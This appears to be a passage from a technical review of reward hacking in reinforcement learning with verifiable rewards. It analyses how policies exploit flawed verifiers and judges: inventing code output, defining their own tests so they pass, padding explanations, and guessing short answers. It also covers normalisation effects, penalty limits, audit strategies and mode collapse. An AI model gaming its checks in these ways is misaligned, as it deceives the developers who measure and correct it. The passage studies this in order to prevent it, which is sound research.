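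Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding chosen flaws to an exact arithmetic checker. They trained two models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, using 500 steps and four responses per problem. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were truly correct after training. Before training, the figures were 20.6% and 16.2%.

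| Verifier used in training | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
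| Accepts anything containing a certain word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The last two verifiers have the same kind of flaw but led to very different results. Rewarding the trigger word also rewarded the behaviour that came with it, so the models did more than insert the word into their usual answers. With the polite word, they began their responses differently but still did mostly correct arithmetic, while with the programming word, they wrote code they could not run and made up its output.

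Egashira and colleagues measured this association with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect verifier. They then ran 51 more training runs of OLMo 3, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and do no harm. The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it were worse.

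The collapse also occurred with Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, so the collapse does not depend on that division. It occurred in a 32-billion-parameter model too. But an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model never wrote the programming word during training, and it learned as well as it did with an exact verifier.

The trigger's reliability also matters. When the programming word led to acceptance only half the time, the models did not exploit it and training was nearly normal. At 80%, the Qwen model's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. The advantage rule can explain this. Even if most of a group consists of exploits that the verifier accepts 80% of the time, a correct answer still has a positive advantage because the verifier always accepts it. The policy can therefore recover while it still samples correct answers. This advantage disappears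 when the trigger always works.

Not all verifier flaws lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some buggy programs pass. The share of false positives stayed flat in two model families and fell slightly in a third. Nearly half of the reward the tests wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs, but these programs were concentrated on particular tasks. A gap in one task's tests gives the policy little to reuse on other tasks. A judge that accepts the same empty formula on every prompt is easier to exploit. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of outputs became a stock opening phrase with no answer after it.

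### Exploitation without group normalisation

Gupta and Joshi say the field's largest gap is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under group-relative training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) provide part of such a theory for a simpler case, in which the policy follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in continuous time. Their model omits groups, sampling noise and division by a standard deviation.

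They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let $p_G$ be the probability of a correct response and $p_H$ the probability of an exploit, meaning a wrong response that the verifier accepts. The acceptance rate is $a=p_G+p_H$, and $q=p_H/a$ is the share of accepted responses that are exploits. Following the gradient can never lower $a$. But correctness is $p_G=a(1-q)$, so with dots for rates of change,

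$$\dot p_G=(1-q)\,\dot a-a\,\dot q.$$

Correctness falls while reward rises whenever the loss from the growing share of exploits, $a\,\dot q$, exceeds the gain from higher acceptance, $(1-q)\,\dot a$.

To find out when $q$ grows, Moya and colleagues define $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ as the gradients of the log-probabilities of producing a correct response, an exploit and a rejected response. The odds of an exploit among accepted responses then change at the rate

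$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_H}{p_G}=a(1-a)\Big[(s_H-s_G)^{\top}(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative and grows with $q$, because exploits contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that turn rejected responses into correct ones also tend to turn correct responses into exploits. For instance, if correct responses are shorter than rejected ones and exploits are shorter still, learning to be brief may at first produce more correct responses and later more exploits. If the first term is negative enough, the share of exploits shrinks.

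The simplest example has one correct response, one exploit and one rejected response. Each has its own adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. If the policy produces the correct response 20% of the time, the exploit 70% and the rejected response 10%, the two accepted responses have the same reward and the same advantage, 0.1. But the push on each score also depends on how often the policy produces that response, so it is 0.07 for the exploit and 0.02 for the correct response. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the exploit's gain lowers the probability of the correct response as well as that of the rejected one. At that moment, acceptance is rising at a rate of 0.0134 and correctness is falling at a rate of 0.0048. This effect comes from using a softmax with separate scores, and a neural network with shared parameters need not behave the same way.

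In simulations where the verifier initially accepted two thirds of the policy's responses, the change in correctness depended on what share of those accepted responses were exploits. Correctness fell throughout when the share was half, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and rose throughout when it was 10%. A small neural network showed the same pattern.

On a single prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation would change only the speed of this process. With many prompts, it could also affect exploitation by changing how much weight each prompt gets.

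Moya and colleagues also trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 language model using standard GRPO with the division. The model had to convert six digits into twelve according to a table, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong elsewhere, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, exploiting and rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 responses per round, the share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five random seeds showed the same pattern, as did a second set of runs with a different initial mixture.

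This run shows that the predicted pattern also occurs with sampled updates and GRPO. There was no matching run without the division, so it is unclear whether the division made matters worse. The task was not too hard for the model, which reached 97.2% when the researchers also checked whether accepted responses were actually correct and used the results to correct the updates.

Moya and colleagues also prove that extra information of this kind is necessary for a general guarantee. The prompts, responses, verdicts and updates would have been the same if every accepted response had been correct. A method that uses only this record therefore cannot guarantee a reduction in exploits without also reducing correct responses, whatever its baseline and scaling.

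### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A judge may have many flaws, most of which the policy never encounters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which flaw the policy will exploit first using a quantity they call exposure. Exposure is the policy's *propensity* to produce a pattern multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern, both measured before training. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses in a training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits in that step.

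The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was trained on mathematics problems with a language-model judge as its only source of reward. The researchers tracked 14 known families of empty or manipulative answers, such as stray symbols and bare assertions that the answer is correct. A separate rule-based checker measured true correctness but did not affect training.

The untrained policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so their exposure was about 70 times lower than that of any pattern the policy later exploited first. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to a short stage of supervised fine-tuning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the doses rotated between three starting policies so that every pattern appeared at every dose. Together, the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples.

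Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 GRPO steps, and each step used 32 prompts with eight responses per prompt. A run counted as exploited if the share of outputs that belonged to one family, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points and was still up by at least that much at the next evaluation. The hard prompts were problems the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy prompts were those it had solved five to seven times.

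| Runs | Prompts | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Four core judges, patterns added | Hard | 7 of 12 |
| Same four judges, patterns added | Easy | 0 of 12 |
| Three further judges, patterns added | Hard | 5 of 9 |
| Control, no patterns added | Hard | 0 of 3 |

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 hard-prompt runs with added patterns. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step took hold. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation, as expected if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards to take hold.

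Six further runs tested the formula with only two added patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In one run, the first pattern appeared in 2.1% of responses and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, which gave an exposure of 3.3. The second had a higher false-positive rate, 90%, but appeared in only 0.6% of responses, for an exposure of 1.35. The first pattern became an established exploit at step 60, and the second never did. In all six runs, the pattern with the higher exposure was the first to be exploited.

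The judges' overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit them. On ordinary answers, one core judge agreed with the true labels 97.9% of the time, while the model it was fine-tuned from agreed 93.3% of the time. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but exploited the original model in only one.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit becomes common. In six runs, a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate became common later, which fits the advantage rule. Once a group consists mostly of exploits that the judge accepts 70% of the time, an exploit that it accepts 90% of the time has a positive advantage.

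### Does the division explain the effect of difficulty?

Lyu and colleagues attribute the absence of exploitation on easy prompts to group normalisation. On a hard prompt, an accepted exploit may be the only rewarded response in its group, so it gets a large advantage. They estimate that an accepted exploit received about 2.6 times as much normalised advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones, based on acceptance rates from the first ten steps for the judges that were vulnerable to exploits.

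Most of that ratio remains without the division. An appendix to the paper gives the corresponding mean-centred advantages, which differ by a factor of about 2.2. But neither the main text nor the appendix reports a training run without the division, so the experiments do not test its effect. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the midpoints of the acceptance rates.

| | Hard prompts | Easy prompts |
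|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate in the first ten steps | 19–23% | 61–67% |
| Advantage of an accepted exploit, group-normalised | 1.7–2.0 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Advantage of an accepted exploit, mean-centred | 0.77–0.81 | 0.33–0.39 |
| Average mean-centred advantage of a pattern the judge accepts 61% of the time | +0.40 | −0.03 |
| Same, for a pattern the judge accepts 90% of the time | +0.69 | +0.26 |

The division accounts for only the increase from 2.2 to 2.6, about 18%. Even this may overstate its effect, since each run used only hard or only easy prompts, and AdamW would largely cancel a divisor that is similar for all prompts in a run.

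The last two rows suggest a better explanation. The advantage of an accepted exploit doesn't account for when the judge rejects the same pattern. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time has a positive average advantage across both outcomes on hard prompts, but not on easy ones, where the judge accepts the policy's ordinary answers about as often. Dividing the advantage by a positive number does not change its sign. Lyu and colleagues tested a score based on this average advantage, and it separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did, mainly because patterns on easy prompts scored lower.

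This effect does not require comparison with a group either. With a constant baseline, exploits would still have to compete with frequent correct answers on easy prompts, so the scarcity of legitimate reward is a likelier cause than normalisation. But a pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time should also become more common on easy prompts, though more slowly, so longer runs might have led to exploitation there. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions, which may have contributed to the result.

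### Training with an exactly measurable goal

In most of these experiments, the true reward is a single verdict on the final answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) introduces a task in which a model's reasons can also be scored exactly. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an action by a software agent, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. The model reads the rules and the decision and explains which features were responsible. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that determines the decision. The true reward is high when an explanation names all the features in one of these sets and few irrelevant ones.

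The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 150 steps, with eight responses per step and group-relative advantages. They used the exact reward in some runs and a deliberately flawed one in others, and measured the true reward in all of them. The true reward was 0.731 before training.

| Reward used in training | True reward afterwards | Steps without signal, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
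| Exact (two seeds) | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.714 | 137 |
| Whether the cited features suffice (two seeds) | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Share of the necessary features cited | 0.692 | 75 |
| Exact, but misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 | 0 |
| Exact, but misreads 15% at random (two seeds) | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Exact, but misreads 30% at random | 0.641 | 0 |
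| Exact, but for rules with one rule missing (two seeds) | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Exact, but a language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |

Two of the flawed rewards do not penalize citing irrelevant features. One rewards citing features that suffice, and the other rewards citing the necessary ones. Policies trained on these rewards padded their explanations with irrelevant features. With the first reward, they ended up citing about eight features on average, although three were often enough. In one run, the flawed reward averaged 0.940 on held-out cases while the true reward was 0.667. The explanations did not get noticeably longer, so a length check would have missed the padding.

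The outcome-only reward failed differently, by providing too little training signal. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so all eight in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps had no signal. A moving-average baseline would not have helped, because a policy cannot improve on a reward that is always 1. The true reward changed little in this run. In a replication with different software, 113 of 150 steps had no signal. The true reward ended lower than in the exact-reward run, by 0.019 with one seed and 0.094 with another, so a policy can get worse in ways that a saturated reward does not detect.

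Random misreading did more damage here than random errors did in the arithmetic experiments. Each explanation has ten features, so misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations. The result also depended on the optimiser. In an earlier version with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on gradient size, the true reward under 15% misreading collapsed to 0.083.

A verifier's scores can be too high or too low overall and still train the policy well. The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations 0.31 to 0.38 too low by the end of training, yet the policies trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. Subtracting the group mean removes any error shared equally by every explanation in the group, so the damage comes from errors in ranking.

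Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. This ranking error rate was 50% for the outcome-only reward, no better than chance, and 21% for the reward based on sufficient features. Verifiers that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, given the same ranking error rate and share of steps with a signal. The ratio was 3.2 in the replication, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5.

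The reward based on sufficient features lowered the true reward by 0.218 relative to exact training in the original experiment, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten replication runs. The drop exceeded two standard errors in seven of the ten. Changing the number of trained parameters, the numerical precision or the amount of initial training did not explain the difference between the original result and the replications.

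## Penalties, added reward terms and direct comparisons under flawed rewards

When a policy starts to exploit a verifier, developers can penalise the exploit. But under standard GRPO, increasing the penalty soon has little further effect, because it also increases the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

### The limit on a penalty

Suppose a checker catches one exploit in a group of $K$ responses and gives it a very low reward. Let $e$ be its deviation from the group mean. All the deviations sum to zero, so the other $K-1$ must add up to $-e$, and their squares must add up to at least $e^2/(K-1)$. With the sample standard deviation $\sigma$, this gives

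$$(K-1)\,\sigma^2\;\ge\; e^2+\frac{e^2}{K-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|e|}{\sigma}\le\frac{K-1}{\sqrt K}.$$

The exploit's advantage therefore cannot fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt K$, as Li, Wang and colleagues prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026). A very large penalty also makes the differences between the other rewards negligible, so the advantages of correct answers, ordinary failures and uncaught exploits all approach $+1/\sqrt K$. For groups of eight, the limits are −2.47 and +0.35 (−2.65 and +0.38 with the population standard deviation), the same as for one wrong answer among seven right ones.

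The limit matters most when developers have the resources to check only some responses. In Li, Wang and colleagues' experiments, one verifier scores every response, and a more reliable one that takes more resources to run audits some of those the first accepts. A standard way to compensate for partial auditing is to divide the correction by the probability of an audit. If a caught exploit should get −0.8 instead of 1.2, the correction is a deduction of 2. With a 28% chance of an audit, each caught exploit then gets $1.2-2/0.28=-5.94$. This makes an exploit's average reward −0.8, as if every accepted response had been audited.

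Because advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, an exploit's average reward does not determine its average advantage. If an audit catches one exploit in a group with four exploits at 1.2 and four ordinary failures at 0.2, the caught exploit's advantage is −2.42, but the three uncaught exploits get +0.59 and the failures only +0.17. The table gives the sum of the exploits' advantages divided by the group size, averaged over which exploits the audit catches.

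| Audit | Group-normalised | Mean-centred |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.468 | +0.25 |
| Every accepted response | −0.468 | −0.25 |
| 28% of accepted responses, with the larger penalty | +0.016 | −0.25 |

The scaled-up penalty has the same average effect as a full audit under mean-centring, but almost no net effect on exploits under group normalisation. Training runs showed the same difference. In one run with group normalisation, exploits made up 19.1% of responses in the last ten steps, compared with 0.8% in the matching run with only mean-centring.

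### Cancelling a caught exploit's reward or reversing it

Even auditing every response may not remove an exploit if the correction only lowers its reward to that of an ordinary failure. Let $a$ be the reward for an accepted response and $b$ the reward for an ordinary failure. If every accepted response in a group is an exploit and the audit lowers their rewards to $b$, all the rewards in the group are equal and the group produces no update. Lowering them to $2b-a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it, reverses the sign of every advantage.

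Li, Wang and colleagues compared the two corrections on LeetCode programming problems. The flawed verifier let a response define its own test function, which the grader then ran. They took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already exploited this flaw in 24% of its responses and trained it for 40 more steps, with 16 responses per prompt. Here $a=3.5$ and $b=0.5$, so the reversed reward is −2.5. The table shows the share of responses that exploited the flaw in the last ten steps.

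| Audited responses | Caught exploits get 0.5 | Caught exploits get −2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted responses (three seeds) | 21.1%, 1.4%, 8.4% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Accepted responses in the eight groups with the fewest acceptances | 46.4% | 0.04% |

Without audits, the share was 53.4%. Cancelling the reward left another source of reinforcement. Some responses defined their own tests but also solved the problem, so they kept their full reward and the model continued to define tests. In the seed that ended with 21.1% exploits, 43% of responses defined their own tests. Reversing the reward cut that figure to 0.12% or less in every seed.

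The exact size of the reversed reward matters little under group normalisation, because any value below $b$ gives the same advantages when a group has only two reward values. Consistent with this, a reward of −0.25 also suppressed the exploit in one run.

The choice of groups to audit mattered more. In a group of 16, an exploit that is the only accepted response has an advantage of 3.75. The advantage falls to 0.97 if eight responses are accepted and to 0.25 if 15 are. An audit therefore removes the most reinforcement in groups with few acceptances. With a reversed reward and a budget of about a third of the accepted responses, auditing those groups first eliminated exploits within about ten steps in all three seeds. Auditing groups in random order left 36% to 52%, and auditing individual responses at random left 46% to 56%. Auditing the groups with the fewest acceptances first also took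 about half as many audits, because the number of accepted responses fell along with the exploits.

With a budget of a tenth, the same strategy left exploits at 40% and 45% in two seeds. Increasing the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 reduced exploits to 2%, but they rose to 10% by the end of the run and reached 45% within ten steps of a continuation. Leaving the penalty at −2.5 and multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 after normalisation reduced exploits to 0.04%. These are single runs, but they fit the limit, which still applies when the penalty is increased before the division but not when a correction is applied after it.

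Removing the division makes scaled-up penalties accurate on average, but they can still hurt performance. On Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the policy can cheat by rewriting the target number, they reduced exploits to below 1% in all three seeds, but the final models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer test problems than models trained with the fewest-acceptances strategy. Accuracy with a full audit stayed within about two points of that strategy's, so the loss came from the noise of rare, very large corrections, not from the penalty itself. The fewest-acceptances strategy also worked without the division, and its accuracy late in training was then 4 to 11 points higher.

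All these runs are short and begin after exploitation is established. They also rely on a second verifier that has no exploitable flaws.

### Small added terms in groups where every response fails

Developers often add terms for formatting, style or intermediate progress to the task reward, with small weights so that the task remains the priority. Group normalisation can cancel these weights because it removes the scale of a group's rewards. If every response in a group fails the task, only the added term varies, and normalisation makes its advantages as large as those correctness would otherwise produce.

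The effect of dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards depends on how often every response in a group is wrong. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, half the responses get a bonus of 0.1 regardless of correctness, and each group has eight responses. Without the division, the bonus has a tenth of the weight of correctness in the expected update. With the division, the bonus has slightly more than a tenth when the policy succeeds half the time, but about half the weight of correctness when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, because two thirds of the groups then contain no correct answer.

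Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied an extreme case. The policy acted as an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps per attempt and four attempts per group. It received a reward of 10 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. At every step it also predicted features of its next observation and received an added reward of $\lambda=0.1$ times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. These added rewards sum to at most 0.1 per attempt, a hundredth of the reward for success.

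The table shows the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over the last six evaluations of each run. Each average has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and most rows are based on only one seed.

| Method | Without prediction reward | With prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.5% | 1.0% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| RLOO | 44.8% | 40.6% |
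| PPO | – | 37.5% |
| Batch normalisation (REINFORCE++) | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| GRPO, leaving out groups where every attempt fails | – | 39.6% |
| GRPO, each reward normalised separately (two seeds) | – | 31.2%, 42.2% |

Standard GRPO and a related method, GiGPO, both collapsed when the prediction reward was added. Both divide by a standard deviation within groups, and none of the methods without that division collapsed. Leaving out the groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, which suggests that those groups caused it. The prediction reward did not improve success under any method that had a matching run without it.

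The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in a dark room. A collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter policy behaved similarly, predicting perfectly but completing no tasks. It visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy policy, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time.

GRPO normalised the scores of all the steps in a group together, up to 200 at once. With 200 scores, an advantage can reach about 14 in magnitude. Wang measured magnitudes of 5 to 9 in failing groups, compared with about 0.1 without the division by the standard deviation. In these groups the division cancels the prediction reward's weight $\lambda$, so reducing $\lambda$ to 0.03 or 0.01 neither shrank the advantages nor prevented the collapse. As the policy succeeds less often, it produces more groups in which the prediction reward is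 the only signal, which worsens the collapse. In a run with groups of eight, the share of such groups rose from 50–60% to 100%. Removing the division after the collapse brought no recovery in 50 steps, presumably because no successes were left to reinforce.

All the runs used AdamW with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Larger steps, which GRPO's larger advantages might have produced, cannot explain the collapse, because GRPO with the division trained normally on the task reward alone. Without the division, AdamW does not restore the prediction reward's influence as long as some groups contain successes, because the much larger gradients from those groups determine the scale of the update.

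For collapse to occur, the policy must also be able to learn to earn the added reward. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, which the policy could not learn to earn, success fell to 23.4% but did not collapse.

The method in the last row of the table imitates GDPO. Wang limited the prediction reward's contribution to 0.1. This prevented the collapse, but in a larger final evaluation both seeds scored below their matched baselines (27.9% against 42.9%, and 32.1% against 40.7%). Separate normalisation stops the prediction reward from taking up the whole range of advantages in a failing group, but it still scales small differences in prediction accuracy up to the size of large ones, so the pressure to be predictable does not weaken as those differences shrink.

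### Added terms that outweigh the task

Removing the division cannot help if the total reward is already higher for the wrong behaviour. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, summed two equally weighted rewards, one for answering a mathematics problem correctly and one for using fewer than 200 tokens.

| Training reward and method | Qwen3 1.7B: pass@4 | Tokens | Qwen3 4B: pass@4 | Tokens |
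|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum, GRPO | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| Sum, without the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO) | 0.174 | 29 | 0.212 | 9 |
| Each reward normalised separately (MO-GRPO) | 0.151 | 9 | 0.217 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct, GRPO | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

All three symmetric ways of combining the rewards led the policy to guess without showing any work. This happened because, when the rewards are summed, a nine-token guess earns 1 for brevity even if it is wrong, and 2 in total if it is right. A worked solution of more than 200 tokens earns 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Short, correct solutions would have earned the most, but the policy settled on guessing before it learned to write them reliably.

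Li, Woo and colleagues prove a version of this for GRPO in a simplified model with two competing actions. One always earns the added reward, and the other only sometimes earns the task reward. Training converges on the first action even if the policy initially favours the second. Their calculations with the exact policy gradient give the same outcome, so this failure does not depend on comparing responses within a group.

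Group normalisation may matter when the weights are unequal. Another experiment added a reward for any negative final answer, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model still learned to answer negatively almost every time. It was right 2% to 3% of the time, for an average reward of about 0.12. Training on correctness alone gave right answers 31% of the time, which would have earned at least 0.28 under the same weights.

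GRPO therefore settled on a policy with less than half the weighted reward that the model could reach. A likely reason is that the division cancels small weights in failing groups, but the main experiments removed the division only with equal weights, so they do not test this. The 4-billion-parameter model did not collapse with the 0.9 and 0.1 weights, perhaps because it solved more problems and so had fewer failing groups.

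The reward in the last row of the table is 0 for any wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct answer and 1 for a short correct answer. A group without correct answers then provides no signal, so it cannot push the model toward shorter answers. This reward kept most of the accuracy of training on correctness alone and cut response length by 33% and 44%. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and short did not work, with pass@4 of 0.142 and 0.219. Long correct solutions received no reward under that rule, so lucky guesses were again the easiest source of reward.

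An added reward term may also be flawed. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images, to help with harmless requests and refuse risky ones. A separate, larger model judged whether each answer did the task or exploited the reward. Adding a reward for mentioning objects in the image, which a program checked by matching keywords, raised the rate of exploitation at all four model sizes. The rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7% at 2 billion parameters and from 11.9% to 14.1% at 32 billion. On questions about charts, where a language model checked whether the answer drew on the image, a similar term lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, though the task also changed.

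### GRPO, RLOO and DAPO with the same flawed reward

Yao and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons of methods under a deliberately exploitable reward. The policy received +5 for one exact refusal sentence, whatever the image or request, and −1 for almost anything else. Other apologetic answers received +1, and answers longer than 15 words lost 0.5 for every five extra words. They trained with each method on 500 examples for two epochs, with eight responses per prompt.

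| Method | Rate of exploitation |
|---|---|
| GRPO, across model sizes | 48–53% |
| RLOO, across model sizes | 67–68% |
| DAPO, 2 billion parameters | 67.2% |
| DAPO, 4 billion parameters | 48.5% |
| DAPO, 8 billion parameters | 45.5% |

They conclude that developers should avoid RLOO and that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable, because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. But the size of this particular reward gap favours GRPO. The table below compares the advantages for rewards of +5 and −1, and shows what RLOO's advantages would have been with rewards of 1 and 0.

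| Exploits out of 8 | GRPO: exploit / other | RLOO, +5 and −1 | RLOO, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 6 / −0.86 | 1 / −0.14 |
| 4 | 1 / −1 | 3.43 / −3.43 | 0.57 / −0.57 |

RLOO's advantages grow with the reward gap, while GRPO's do not. In this comparison, RLOO's advantages were 2.3 to 3.4 times as large as GRPO's, and larger still when long answers lost points. With rewards of 1 and 0, they would have been smaller than GRPO's. The comparison therefore changes the size of the update as well as the method.

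All three methods used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, and the paper does not name the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, RLOO would have taken much larger steps than GRPO. AdamW would have cancelled most of that difference, but the KL penalty would still have been stronger relative to the reward under GRPO. The penalty had a weight of 0.04 under every method, and GRPO divides the rewards by a standard deviation of 2 to 3, which makes the penalty two to three times as strong by comparison. GRPO therefore held the policy closer to its starting point.

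RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO was slowest, so the figures may reflect how far each method had progressed when training stopped. Refusing a risky request did not count as exploitation, so even a policy that always gave the rewarded sentence would score below 100%. A maximum of about 67% on this test set would explain RLOO's nearly identical results across model sizes and DAPO's result at 2 billion parameters. Runs with separately tuned learning rates, or with rewards of 1 and 0, would show whether GRPO reduces exploitation or only delays it.

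The DAPO results are a separate problem for the explanation based on normalisation. DAPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, yet at 2 billion parameters the policy exploited the reward as often as with RLOO. DAPO differs in giving every token in the batch the same weight instead of averaging over each response. When the exploit is a short sentence, this would reduce the probability of longer answers more strongly. That might explain the result at 2 billion parameters, but not the improvement at 4 and 8 billion. Yao and colleagues credit DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they say protect variety only in larger models, but they report a single clipping value of 0.2 and no runs that vary it.

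### Does normalising within one prompt encourage reward hacking?

The recommendation to use GRPO appears to contradict *REINFORCE++*, in which Hu and colleagues argue for batch normalisation. As Liu and colleagues summarise the argument, optimising too heavily within a single prompt can lead to reward hacking and poorer generalisation, especially when the responses vary little.

The Dark Room results support part of this argument. GRPO collapsed and REINFORCE++ did not, in a setting where the task rewards within a group were often identical. But RLOO and GRPO without division by the standard deviation also avoided the collapse, and both compare each response only with others to the same prompt. In that setting, therefore, dividing by the standard deviation caused the collapse, and comparing responses within a prompt did not cause it on its own.

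The size of the exploit's reward explains most of the apparent conflict with the multimodal results. Dividing by the group's spread enlarged the prediction reward, which was tiny compared with the reward for success, and reduced the refusal reward, which was large. The division also reduces large penalties, which is why making a penalty harsher helps so little. Group normalisation therefore removes the protection of giving an unreliable term a small weight, but it gives some protection when a flawed reward has a very large range.

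When an exploit earns about as much as a correct answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes little difference. *Multi-Reward Hacking* found nearly the same collapse with and without the division when the rewards were weighted equally. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, which used a right-or-wrong checker, the policy also collapsed under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

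The reward gap does not explain why DAPO's results depended so strongly on model size. The multimodal comparison also left out batch normalisation, so it cannot show whether REINFORCE++ would have resisted the refusal exploit. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation would have reduced the large reward gap much as GRPO does, without enlarging small differences in groups with nearly equal rewards.

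## Loss of variety in a model's answers

Training can narrow the range of a policy's answers even when the verifier is always correct. Many prompts have more than one acceptable answer, and even a mathematics problem with one correct answer can usually be solved in several ways. A right-or-wrong checker gives all of these the same reward, so the policy can drop all but one without losing reward. This concentration on one or a few responses when many would be acceptable is called mode collapse.

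### Why common correct answers displace rare ones

The expected reward on a prompt is the total probability of its correct responses. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that a policy that always gives the same correct response therefore scores as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over all the correct responses. The course of training determines which of the two the policy comes to resemble.

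Suppose a prompt has 20 possible answers, each with its own adjustable score, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Three answers are correct, with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10%, and the other 30% is spread evenly over 17 wrong ones. All three correct answers have the same mean-centred advantage, 0.3, but as in the earlier example of a common exploit, the expected push on an answer's score is its advantage multiplied by its probability.

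| Answer | Probability | Push on its score | Rate of change of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct | 40% | +0.12 | +0.0243 |
| Second correct | 20% | +0.06 | +0.0001 |
| Third correct | 10% | +0.03 | −0.0029 |
| 17 wrong answers together | 30% | −0.012 each | −0.0215 |

The third answer earns the full reward every time but still loses probability, because the scores of the more common correct answers rise faster. This widens the gap, which makes the next update more lopsided.

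If the three correct answers start out equally likely, each gets the same push on average, and without sampling noise they would stay equally likely. But a group of eight rarely contains all three equally often, so some get a larger push by chance and appear more often in later groups.

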